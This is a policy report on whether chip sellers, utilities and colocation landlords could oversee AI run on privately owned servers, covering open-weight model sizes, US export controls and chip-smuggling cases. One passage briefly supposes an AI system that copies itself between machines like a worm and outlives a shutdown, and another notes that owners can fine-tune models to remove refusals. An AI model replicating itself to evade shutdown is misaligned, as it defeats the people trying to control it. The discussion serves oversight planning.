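# Chip Sellers, Utilities and Data-Centre Landlords as Overseers of Privately Run AI

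## What changes when AI runs on privately owned racks?

Many proposals for overseeing powerful AI rely on the companies that own the computers it runs on. Most people and organisations use advanced models through cloud companies, which rent out servers in their data centres over the internet. A cloud company knows who pays, keeps records of use and can close an account. An organisation that buys its own servers and downloads a model doesn't need a cloud company. The outside parties still involved are the firms that design and sell the chips and servers, the electricity utility and, if the servers are in rented space, the landlord. The chips could also help with oversight if their makers built in functions that report or restrict their use.

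How much oversight chip sellers, utilities and data-centre landlords could provide depends on what each can see and stop, what the law allows, and whether powerful AI is moving onto private hardware. Owners can already run strong models on their own machines, but there is little evidence that they do so on a large scale.

### Models, chips and racks

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the expensive process that sets them. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or a software agent takes its next step. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and handle requests on servers that they or a partner control. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. When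 the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explained that other organisations could host and modify the model themselves.

Inference on a large model normally needs AI chips, which are processors built or widely used for AI work. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs joined by fast links. A rack is the cabinet that houses servers and their power and network connections. A private rack holds AI servers owned by the organisation or person using them, whether on the owner's premises or in rented space.

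Rented space can mean two arrangements. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It runs the machines and has an account for each customer. A colocation provider rents out space, power, cooling and connectivity for servers that its customers own. Both may operate from the same building, but colocation customers control their own machines, and the provider may see little of what happens inside the locked cabinets.

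Running a downloaded model used to take specialist software skills as well as expensive chips. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces how a free program called llama.cpp reduced the need for both. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. The program relies on quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory but loses some precision. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters fits in the memory of a normal computer. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 families of hardware, and popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio depended on it.

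### The memory arithmetic

Memory is the main hardware requirement for a large model. The weights have to sit close to the processor because it reads through them again for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. The memory they need in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs about 500 GB. A standard server of the early 2020s, with eight 80 GB chips, has 640 GB. That leaves 140 GB of working space, much of which holds intermediate results for each conversation in progress. Longer texts and more simultaneous users require more working space.

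Kimi K3 is a hard test of this arithmetic. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 TB. Part of the difference is a scaling factor shared by each block of 32 weights, which raises the average to about 4.25 bits per weight. The rest is probably material that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

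An owner would need twenty 80 GB chips to hold that file, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. Dell's XE9780 server, on sale in late 2026, can hold it alone, and Dell's model catalogue lists the server as compatible with Kimi K3. Its eight Nvidia B300 chips have a little over 2 TB of memory between them, enough for the weights and roughly half a terabyte of working space. An owner with many users and long documents would want more than one of these servers.

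Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, because it sends each token through 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks. This reduces the computation per token but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need a different set of sub-networks.

Many strong models are much smaller. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks open-weight models by its Progress Index, a composite measure of capability. The table below lists sizes and scores from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* in autumn 2026, along with the memory each model's weights would occupy at exactly 4 bits per weight.

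| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips to hold them | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 341 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 387 GB | 5 | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 | 323 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 321 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 90 GB | 2 | 320 |
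| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 | 318 |

These minimum figures exclude working space, and an owner might have to quantise some of the models first. The smallest model in the table scores slightly higher than one from the same company with thirteen times as many parameters. Memory is therefore a weak guide to capability, which complicates any rule that applies only to installations above a certain size.

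### Is AI moving onto private hardware?

People who run AI only on local hardware give up some capability. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on one top gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The comparison is also more than a year old, and the lag may have changed by late 2026.

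Owners of full servers can run larger models and get closer to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap on its composite index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Narrower tests tend to give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). FutureSearch cites US government evaluators who estimated that one DeepSeek model was about eight months behind.

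A model that lags by half a year can still be dangerous. In a test that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded against six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a private server could attempt the same work, and no hosting company would be able to notice.

It is harder to establish how much inference already runs on privately owned hardware. Lee and colleagues describe cloud services as the predominant route by which language models reach users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers of closed models. Epoch AI also calculated that the share of the world's AI computing power held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in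 early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

At first sight, Nvidia's latest sales suggest that buying is shifting away from hyperscalers, the handful of largest cloud and internet companies. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscalers and the other $47.5 billion, up 195%, to a category covering AI clouds, industry and enterprise. These growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56% in a year.

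The two sets of figures are compatible because Epoch counts the stock of chips accumulated up to 2025, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves, while Nvidia reports its own sales in one later quarter. More importantly, Nvidia's fast-growing category mixes neoclouds with companies that buy servers for their own use. A neocloud keeps customer accounts and can suspend them, so a shift from Amazon to CoreWeave would leave the cloud model of oversight largely intact. Epoch's ownership data cannot show how chips divide between these two groups, because Epoch has no comprehensive breakdown of the chips it assigns to "Other" owners.

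Growth in open-weight models is also weak evidence of growth in private racks. Artificial Analysis lists more than two dozen hosted offerings of GLM-5.3, so a company that prefers an open model can still rent access to it. The 7,681 contributions to llama.cpp that Lee and colleagues analysed show strong interest from chip vendors, but the researchers note that contributions measure engineering work and do not directly measure adoption.

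None of these figures measures inference on private racks separately. They suggest that private hardware can run models some months behind the frontier, and that most large-scale capacity still belongs to a few companies. The size of the remainder in private hands is uncertain. Even a small share could matter for oversight if it included the users with the most reason to avoid a cloud.

### What oversight loses without a cloud

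The case for using clouds as overseers received its fullest statement from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compared cloud companies with airlines, which verify passengers' identities and must sometimes deny boarding, and with banks, which keep records and act against illicit payments. On this model a cloud company would take on four roles:

- **Securer:** it protects models and data against theft, and the infrastructure against attack.
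- **Record keeper:** it keeps high-level information on who uses how much computing power, which helps investigators trace an incident to a real person or company.
- **Verifier:** it checks customers' identities and some facts about their activities, such as whether a deployed system has a required licence.
- **Enforcer:** it restricts or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

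The proposal concerned frontier systems, whose developers need tens of thousands of chips and often rent them because of the upfront cost. Heim and colleagues also wanted the duties to cover companies that supply their own computing power, so that none could avoid them by treating the use as internal. A well-drafted law can extend the duties to a large AI company with its own data centres, but applying them to thousands of smaller owners is a different administrative task.

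Cloud providers already perform parts of these roles, especially when they serve the model themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the controls that major providers apply during inference. The providers meter each request and link it to an account. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though some customers can get an exemption, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Anthropic can slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms reviewed had a working commercial basis. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater checked seven of them, so they are best read as informed judgements about a fast-changing market.

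A company that only rents out chips sees less than one that serves the model. Heim and colleagues concluded that such a provider could probably tell training from inference and estimate how much computing a customer had used, based on billing and basic technical data. It could not check which training data a customer used, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A fair comparison therefore sets private racks against a cloud provider that can see only some of what its customers do but can reliably cut them off.

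A privately owned rack may have no outside monitoring and no safeguards beyond its owner's control. For an open-weight model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor, Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all", meaning no common point at which an outsider could observe its use. The same is true of a company's server if its owner keeps the logs in-house and lets nobody else administer the machine. The owner can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A cloud provider can still apply a separate filter or suspend the account after such a change, but on a private rack the owner controls the filter too.

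Ansari's ratings show how heavily existing controls depend on a cooperative operator. Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level operator with its own infrastructure, and none as fully adequate. An ordinary company or hobbyist has fewer resources than a state but also controls the machine, which is the reason for most of those ratings. For local use, Ansari falls back on controlling the hardware itself, which would involve the businesses that supply it.

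### The suppliers that remain

Several companies help make and sell the Dell server that can hold Kimi K3. Nvidia designs the B300 chip and pays TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, to make it. Dell builds the server around eight of these chips and sells it directly or through distributors and resellers. In an indirect sale, the company that sells to the final customer may be two contracts away from Nvidia. Export rules already require sellers to check some destinations and users, but a domestic sale to a private buyer involves fewer checks.

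After delivery, the buyer might install the server in its own building or rent a cabinet from a colocation provider. If the buyer owns the building, it may also be the electric utility's customer. In a colocation building, the landlord usually holds the electricity account, and the utility may never learn who owns the server or how much of the building's electricity it uses. A small installation in an office has no data-centre landlord.

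Chip sellers have the most power before delivery, when they can refuse an order. After that, their influence is limited to repairs, warranties and software updates, and they may lose track of a server entirely if the buyer resells it. Landlords and utilities deal with the site for as long as it operates. They can cut off the power or cooling a server constantly needs, but their ordinary business gives them little reason to know which model it runs.

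Software suppliers are also gaining influence over local AI. The founding team of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, joined Hugging Face, the main online library for open models, in February 2026. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia would design the leading chips, run the library from which many owners download their models and employ llama.cpp's core maintainers. Lee and colleagues argue that local inference moves control towards hardware vendors, model distributors and maintainers. Their argument concerns which hardware and formats work well and does not establish that anyone can supervise use. An owner who already has the weights and the program can disconnect the server from the internet and keep running the model.

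Lawyers call a company a gatekeeper if it can prevent wrongdoing by withholding goods or services that the wrongdoer needs. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for penalising a gatekeeper that fails to step in. First, there must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to prevent the misconduct. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce it to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

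The case for enlisting suppliers is strongest when the operator of a dangerous system is anonymous, abroad or indifferent to punishment. A hospital or bank with a private rack is easier to deter directly because it has managers, assets and a reputation to lose. In either case, suppliers seem to have little private incentive to oversee their customers, since a seller earns money from each server and a utility from each unit of electricity, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on others.

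Kraakman's remaining conditions are harder to meet together, because the suppliers with the most control over a running server generally know the least about how it is used. Nvidia has few close competitors, so its refusal could matter a lot, but a buyer turned away by one reseller can try another or look for used equipment. A local utility may have no rival, although a determined owner can install a generator. The difficulty of detection varies just as much. A seller can easily ask for identity documents, but learning what a customer does with a model two years later could require inspection or special functions in the chip.

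### Four aims of oversight

Whether that mismatch defeats supplier oversight depends on what a government wants suppliers to achieve. Blocking forbidden buyers is the goal that requires the least information. The seller needs to know who the customer is, who controls the customer and where the server will go, but not which model the server will run. Forbidden buyers can still get servers through front companies or resale, and once they have one, the seller can no longer stop them by refusing a sale.

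Finding large unreported deployments requires someone to combine sales records from different sellers, or compare those records with information about sites and electricity use. One distributor may sell four servers to a company that buys forty more elsewhere, and neither seller would notice anything unusual. Owners could respond to these checks by spreading their machines over several buildings or legal entities. Ansari also notes that many small inference deployments may together rival one concentrated deployment, even though no single site crosses a threshold for detection.

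A government might instead accept private ownership and require safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, filters on dangerous requests or logs that investigators can examine later. This would require much more of suppliers, who can't tell whether a filter is on from the buyer's identity or the size of the installation. An owner could also switch the filter off the day after an inspection. Unless the hardware can provide trustworthy evidence about the software running on it, enforcement would depend on the owner's assurances and occasional visits.

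When a dangerous AI system has to be shut down, speed matters more than detailed knowledge of the system. Heim and colleagues give the example of disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A landlord or utility can cut the power without understanding the model, but somebody must first trace the activity to the right site, and cutting off a whole building could disable other tenants' servers. Shutting down one server also doesn't eliminate an open-weight model, because other people have downloaded its weights. And a system that has already copied itself elsewhere will keep running there after the first rack loses power.

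## What have export controls already required of chip sellers?

Export control is the main area of law that already requires chip sellers to find out who their customers are. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Since 2022 BIS has extended the rules from companies that ship AI chips to the factories that make the chips and, in November 2026, to foreign data centres that rent them out.

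### How a licence requirement works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code and technical criteria. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A seller first works out whether its product meets the criteria, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the seller has to apply before shipping. Officials review the application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means they will normally refuse, or "case-by-case" review, which means they weigh each application on its merits.

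The rules apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country. Many of Nvidia's chips go from TSMC in Taiwan to foreign buyers without entering the United States. BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

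A company that ships a listed item without the required licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. But controls based on the buyer's intended use generally apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of that use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more.

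BIS's standing guidance lists "red flags" that should make a seller suspicious, such as a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business or a final delivery address that belongs to a freight company. A seller that notices a red flag must resolve it before going ahead. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally accept what the customer says, unless a specific rule requires more. This duty is lighter than a bank's, because banks must verify every customer even when nothing looks wrong.

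### Measuring a chip

Most of the chip rules depend on total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The legal formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chip makers count each step as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, which can double the advertised figure.

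Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same.

TPP does not measure memory. The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but 80 GB of memory rather than 141 GB. A rule based on TPP alone would treat the two chips alike, even though an owner who wants to run a large downloaded model would much prefer the H200.

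### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls in October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explained that the controls covered certain advanced chips, as well as transactions for supercomputers. BIS added that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented US officials from checking how those companies used the goods.

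The first version covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and fast enough links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 was covered because it scored 4,992 and had fast links. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower links and so needed no licence.

BIS closed that gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule dropped the test for link speed and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit. BIS also began to require licences for sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, so a seller shipping to Singapore, for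 example, had to find out who owned the buyer.

The Biden administration added more checks in its last weeks. A December 2024 rule included eight new red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 BIS added requirements for foundries, which are contract manufacturers such as TSMC, and for the companies that package and test chips. A foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for, so *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires it to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS trusts the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

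Under the presumption, a foundry with no evidence either way has to seek a licence, whereas a distributor with no grounds for suspicion can usually complete a sale. This rule comes closer than any other chip rule to making a seller prove that an order is harmless. It is practical partly because there are only a few advanced foundries, and they can examine the design they are about to manufacture.

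The same month, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It sorted countries into tiers and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed models. It largely exempted small orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

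BIS issued new guidance for chip sellers at the same time. Its red flags included customers who had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, orders with no installation address, and data centres that could not confirm they had enough power, cooling and space for the servers. Utilities and landlords know a data centre's capacity best, so the guidance gave sellers a reason to ask them about it. A separate policy statement warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence. Both documents relied on the existing knowledge standard and created no general duty to investigate every buyer.

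### Conditions on selling the H200 to China

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January, relaxed the policy for some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review and attached the most detailed list of seller duties so far. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

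The exporter has to certify or document that:

- **US customers come first:** exports will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users.
- **Volume stays under a cap:** the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- **The use is permitted:** the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no prohibited party will get remote access to them.
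- **The recipient screens remote users:** the exporter obtains a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and gives it to BIS. It also supplies a list of intended remote users with links to China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **The site is secure:** the exporter describes the recipient's physical security.
- **A laboratory checks each shipment:** an independent US laboratory confirms the chips' technical specifications before they leave the country.

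The cap covers the period from the product's launch to the date of the application. If a company had sold 600,000 H200s for use in the United States in that time, it could export up to 300,000 to China and Macau. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. The tests can show whether a chip is faster than the licence allows, but not who will use it.

If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. These terms apply to the use of a chip long after its sale, but the exporter learns about that use mainly from the recipient, which has an interest in keeping its supply. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely "using any methods it deems appropriate". It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork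 at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough time to seriously investigate a customer's customers.

The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. There is also little current trade to test the conditions on. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

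### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could still rent one abroad, for example from a data centre in Malaysia that had bought it lawfully. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014.

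BIS restricted this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public comment period ended. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but it concerns the same kinds of hardware.

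Press reports have accurately described a threshold of 12 million TPP and new licences for five countries, but these belong to separate controls.

A worldwide control covers how data centres use the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Wiley both give the threshold for a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

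The second control depends on the destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to places or users that a licence doesn't allow. The 12 million threshold doesn't apply to this control. Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

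The table applies the two controls to some simple cases, leaving aside other licence exceptions.

| Where the chips go | Who uses them | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia | Chinese company renting 15 million TPP | Yes, because of the use |
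| German company's data centre in Germany | Chinese company renting 5 million TPP | No |
| German company's data centre in Germany | Chinese company renting 15 million TPP | Yes, because of the use |
| Ohio company's office in Ohio | The company's own staff | No |

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of roughly 54,000 in a standard server, so about 28 eight-chip servers would reach the limit. Since one such server can hold Kimi K3, a Chinese customer could rent enough B300s to run more than two dozen copies without triggering the worldwide control. BIS says it aims to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but a threshold this high does little to restrict inference on a modest scale.

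BIS anticipated that operators might divide their capacity among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, count as one data centre. But the threshold might not catch a customer that rented 10 million TPP from each of three unrelated companies, since none of them would see the total.

The rule also imposes duties after the hardware is delivered. If a foreign data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that party took no part in the original export. BIS treats the new arrangement as a change in the use of the hardware, so it does not have to classify the rental itself as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

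Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat could work even if BIS would struggle to penalise the earlier arrangements, because an operator that depends on Nvidia will want the company's next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past deployments "contestable", so the agency may have to defend them in court.

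Data centres, foreign foundries and exporters must check whether people in the restricted countries own their customers, directly or indirectly. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To rely on that exception, an operator would need to know what its customer is computing, which a company that only rents out chips may be unable to verify. Corporate records of ownership are easier to obtain, though shell companies can make them misleading.

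The November rule also made it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption about advanced chips when the designer is in certain countries, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country. These threats may give foreign regulators a reason to supervise data centres that US officials can't easily inspect.

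### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can reverse its own policies quickly, as it did with the H200. Members of Congress want to put some limits into law. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If so, H200 exports could still go ahead under the January conditions, but Congress could block individual licences. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

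Senator Banks got the measure into the Senate version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators still had to agree a single text.

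On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips.

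As of 4 December, leaders had yet to release the final text, so none of these measures was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes the bill a promising way to enact them, but individual provisions can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a related chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill.

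### Where the authority stops

These rules are good evidence that a government can make chip sellers screen buyers. Sellers have had to check who owns the companies buying from them, obtain statements about intended use and refuse orders. Some have had to collect information about people who would use the chips only over a network. The law doesn't ensure that sellers perform these duties well, and smugglers have continued to get controlled chips into China.

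The precedent is much weaker for a purely domestic sale. In the January 2026 rule, BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country, so a server sale between two companies in Ohio doesn't count as one. The November rule regulates much of what a data centre in Malaysia does, but only because the chips are abroad and BIS still has jurisdiction over them. A data centre in Ohio that rents out the same chips seems to fall outside the rule, even if the customer is Chinese, since BIS wrote the control for overseas data centres.

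Domestic sellers do have one relevant duty. A dealer in Ohio can be liable for selling a server to a local buyer if the dealer knows the buyer plans to ship it to China without a licence. The knowledge standard applies here too, so the dealer can't safely ignore it when a buyer asks for export packaging and gives a freight company's address. But once the dealer is satisfied that the server will stay in the country, the dealer has no general reason under export law to ask which model the buyer will run or what safeguards the buyer will use.

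Chip companies may still know a good deal about their domestic market. To apply for an H200 licence, an exporter must tell BIS how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, a figure needed to calculate the 50% cap. This national total doesn't show who owns each server, and the exporter supplies it only because it wants to sell to China. Requiring sellers to record individual domestic buyers would need a legal basis other than chips crossing a border.

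## How well have sellers policed their own customers?

US rules have required chip sellers to screen foreign buyers since 2022, yet large numbers of controlled chips have reached China. Smugglers deceived some sellers, and prosecutors accuse people tied to one server maker of taking part in the smuggling. The best-documented test of Nvidia's own vetting is its dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The first known suspicion of Megaspeed came from the US government rather than Nvidia. In autumn 2026, Nvidia used its power over its buyers to set terms that also covered those buyers' customers.

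### How many chips have smugglers moved?

A widely cited estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied on public evidence and had to make assumptions about unreported smuggling.

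In July 2025 the Financial Times used a different measure, calculating from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rented lawfully in other countries.

Criminal cases give a minimum estimate of the scale of chip smuggling. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations since the Trump administration took office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars in total. These cases show that the trade is large, but not what share of it investigators catch.

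Black-market profits are a strong incentive. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

### How servers pass through intermediaries

The largest known case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people tied to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. The indictment did not name Super Micro as a defendant. One of the three pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

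Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. They also accuse the defendants of setting out dummy servers for inspectors to find. If that is true, an inspector who only counts machines can be misled.

The case also suggests that the bottom of the range of smuggling estimates for 2024, 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, is too low. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, the $2.5 billion in alleged sales would cover about 62,500 chips, though not all of those sales took place in 2024.

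A Texas case shows how smugglers can exploit domestic sales. In December 2025 prosecutors announced that a Houston-area businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It used straw purchasers, who buy goods in their own names for someone else, and told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

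A seller that believed such a buyer would have seen an ordinary domestic order, which needs no export licence. The seller could have caught the lie only by investigating the buyer's business or checking later that the chips were still there.

Nvidia is often one step further from the final buyer, because server makers and distributors resell most of its chips. When a House committee asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, about the Super Micro charges, he replied, "I don't know what that case has to do with Nvidia." He may be right about legal responsibility, since a server maker answers for its own exports. But if Nvidia leaves the vetting to server makers, it depends on their honesty.

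### Megaspeed

Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Teter testified on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia's review had found no red flags. According to AsiaOne, neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns. A lack of revenue is ambiguous in a new cloud company, which needs chips before it has anything to rent out. But it raises the question of who is paying for the chips, which makes the company's ownership relevant.

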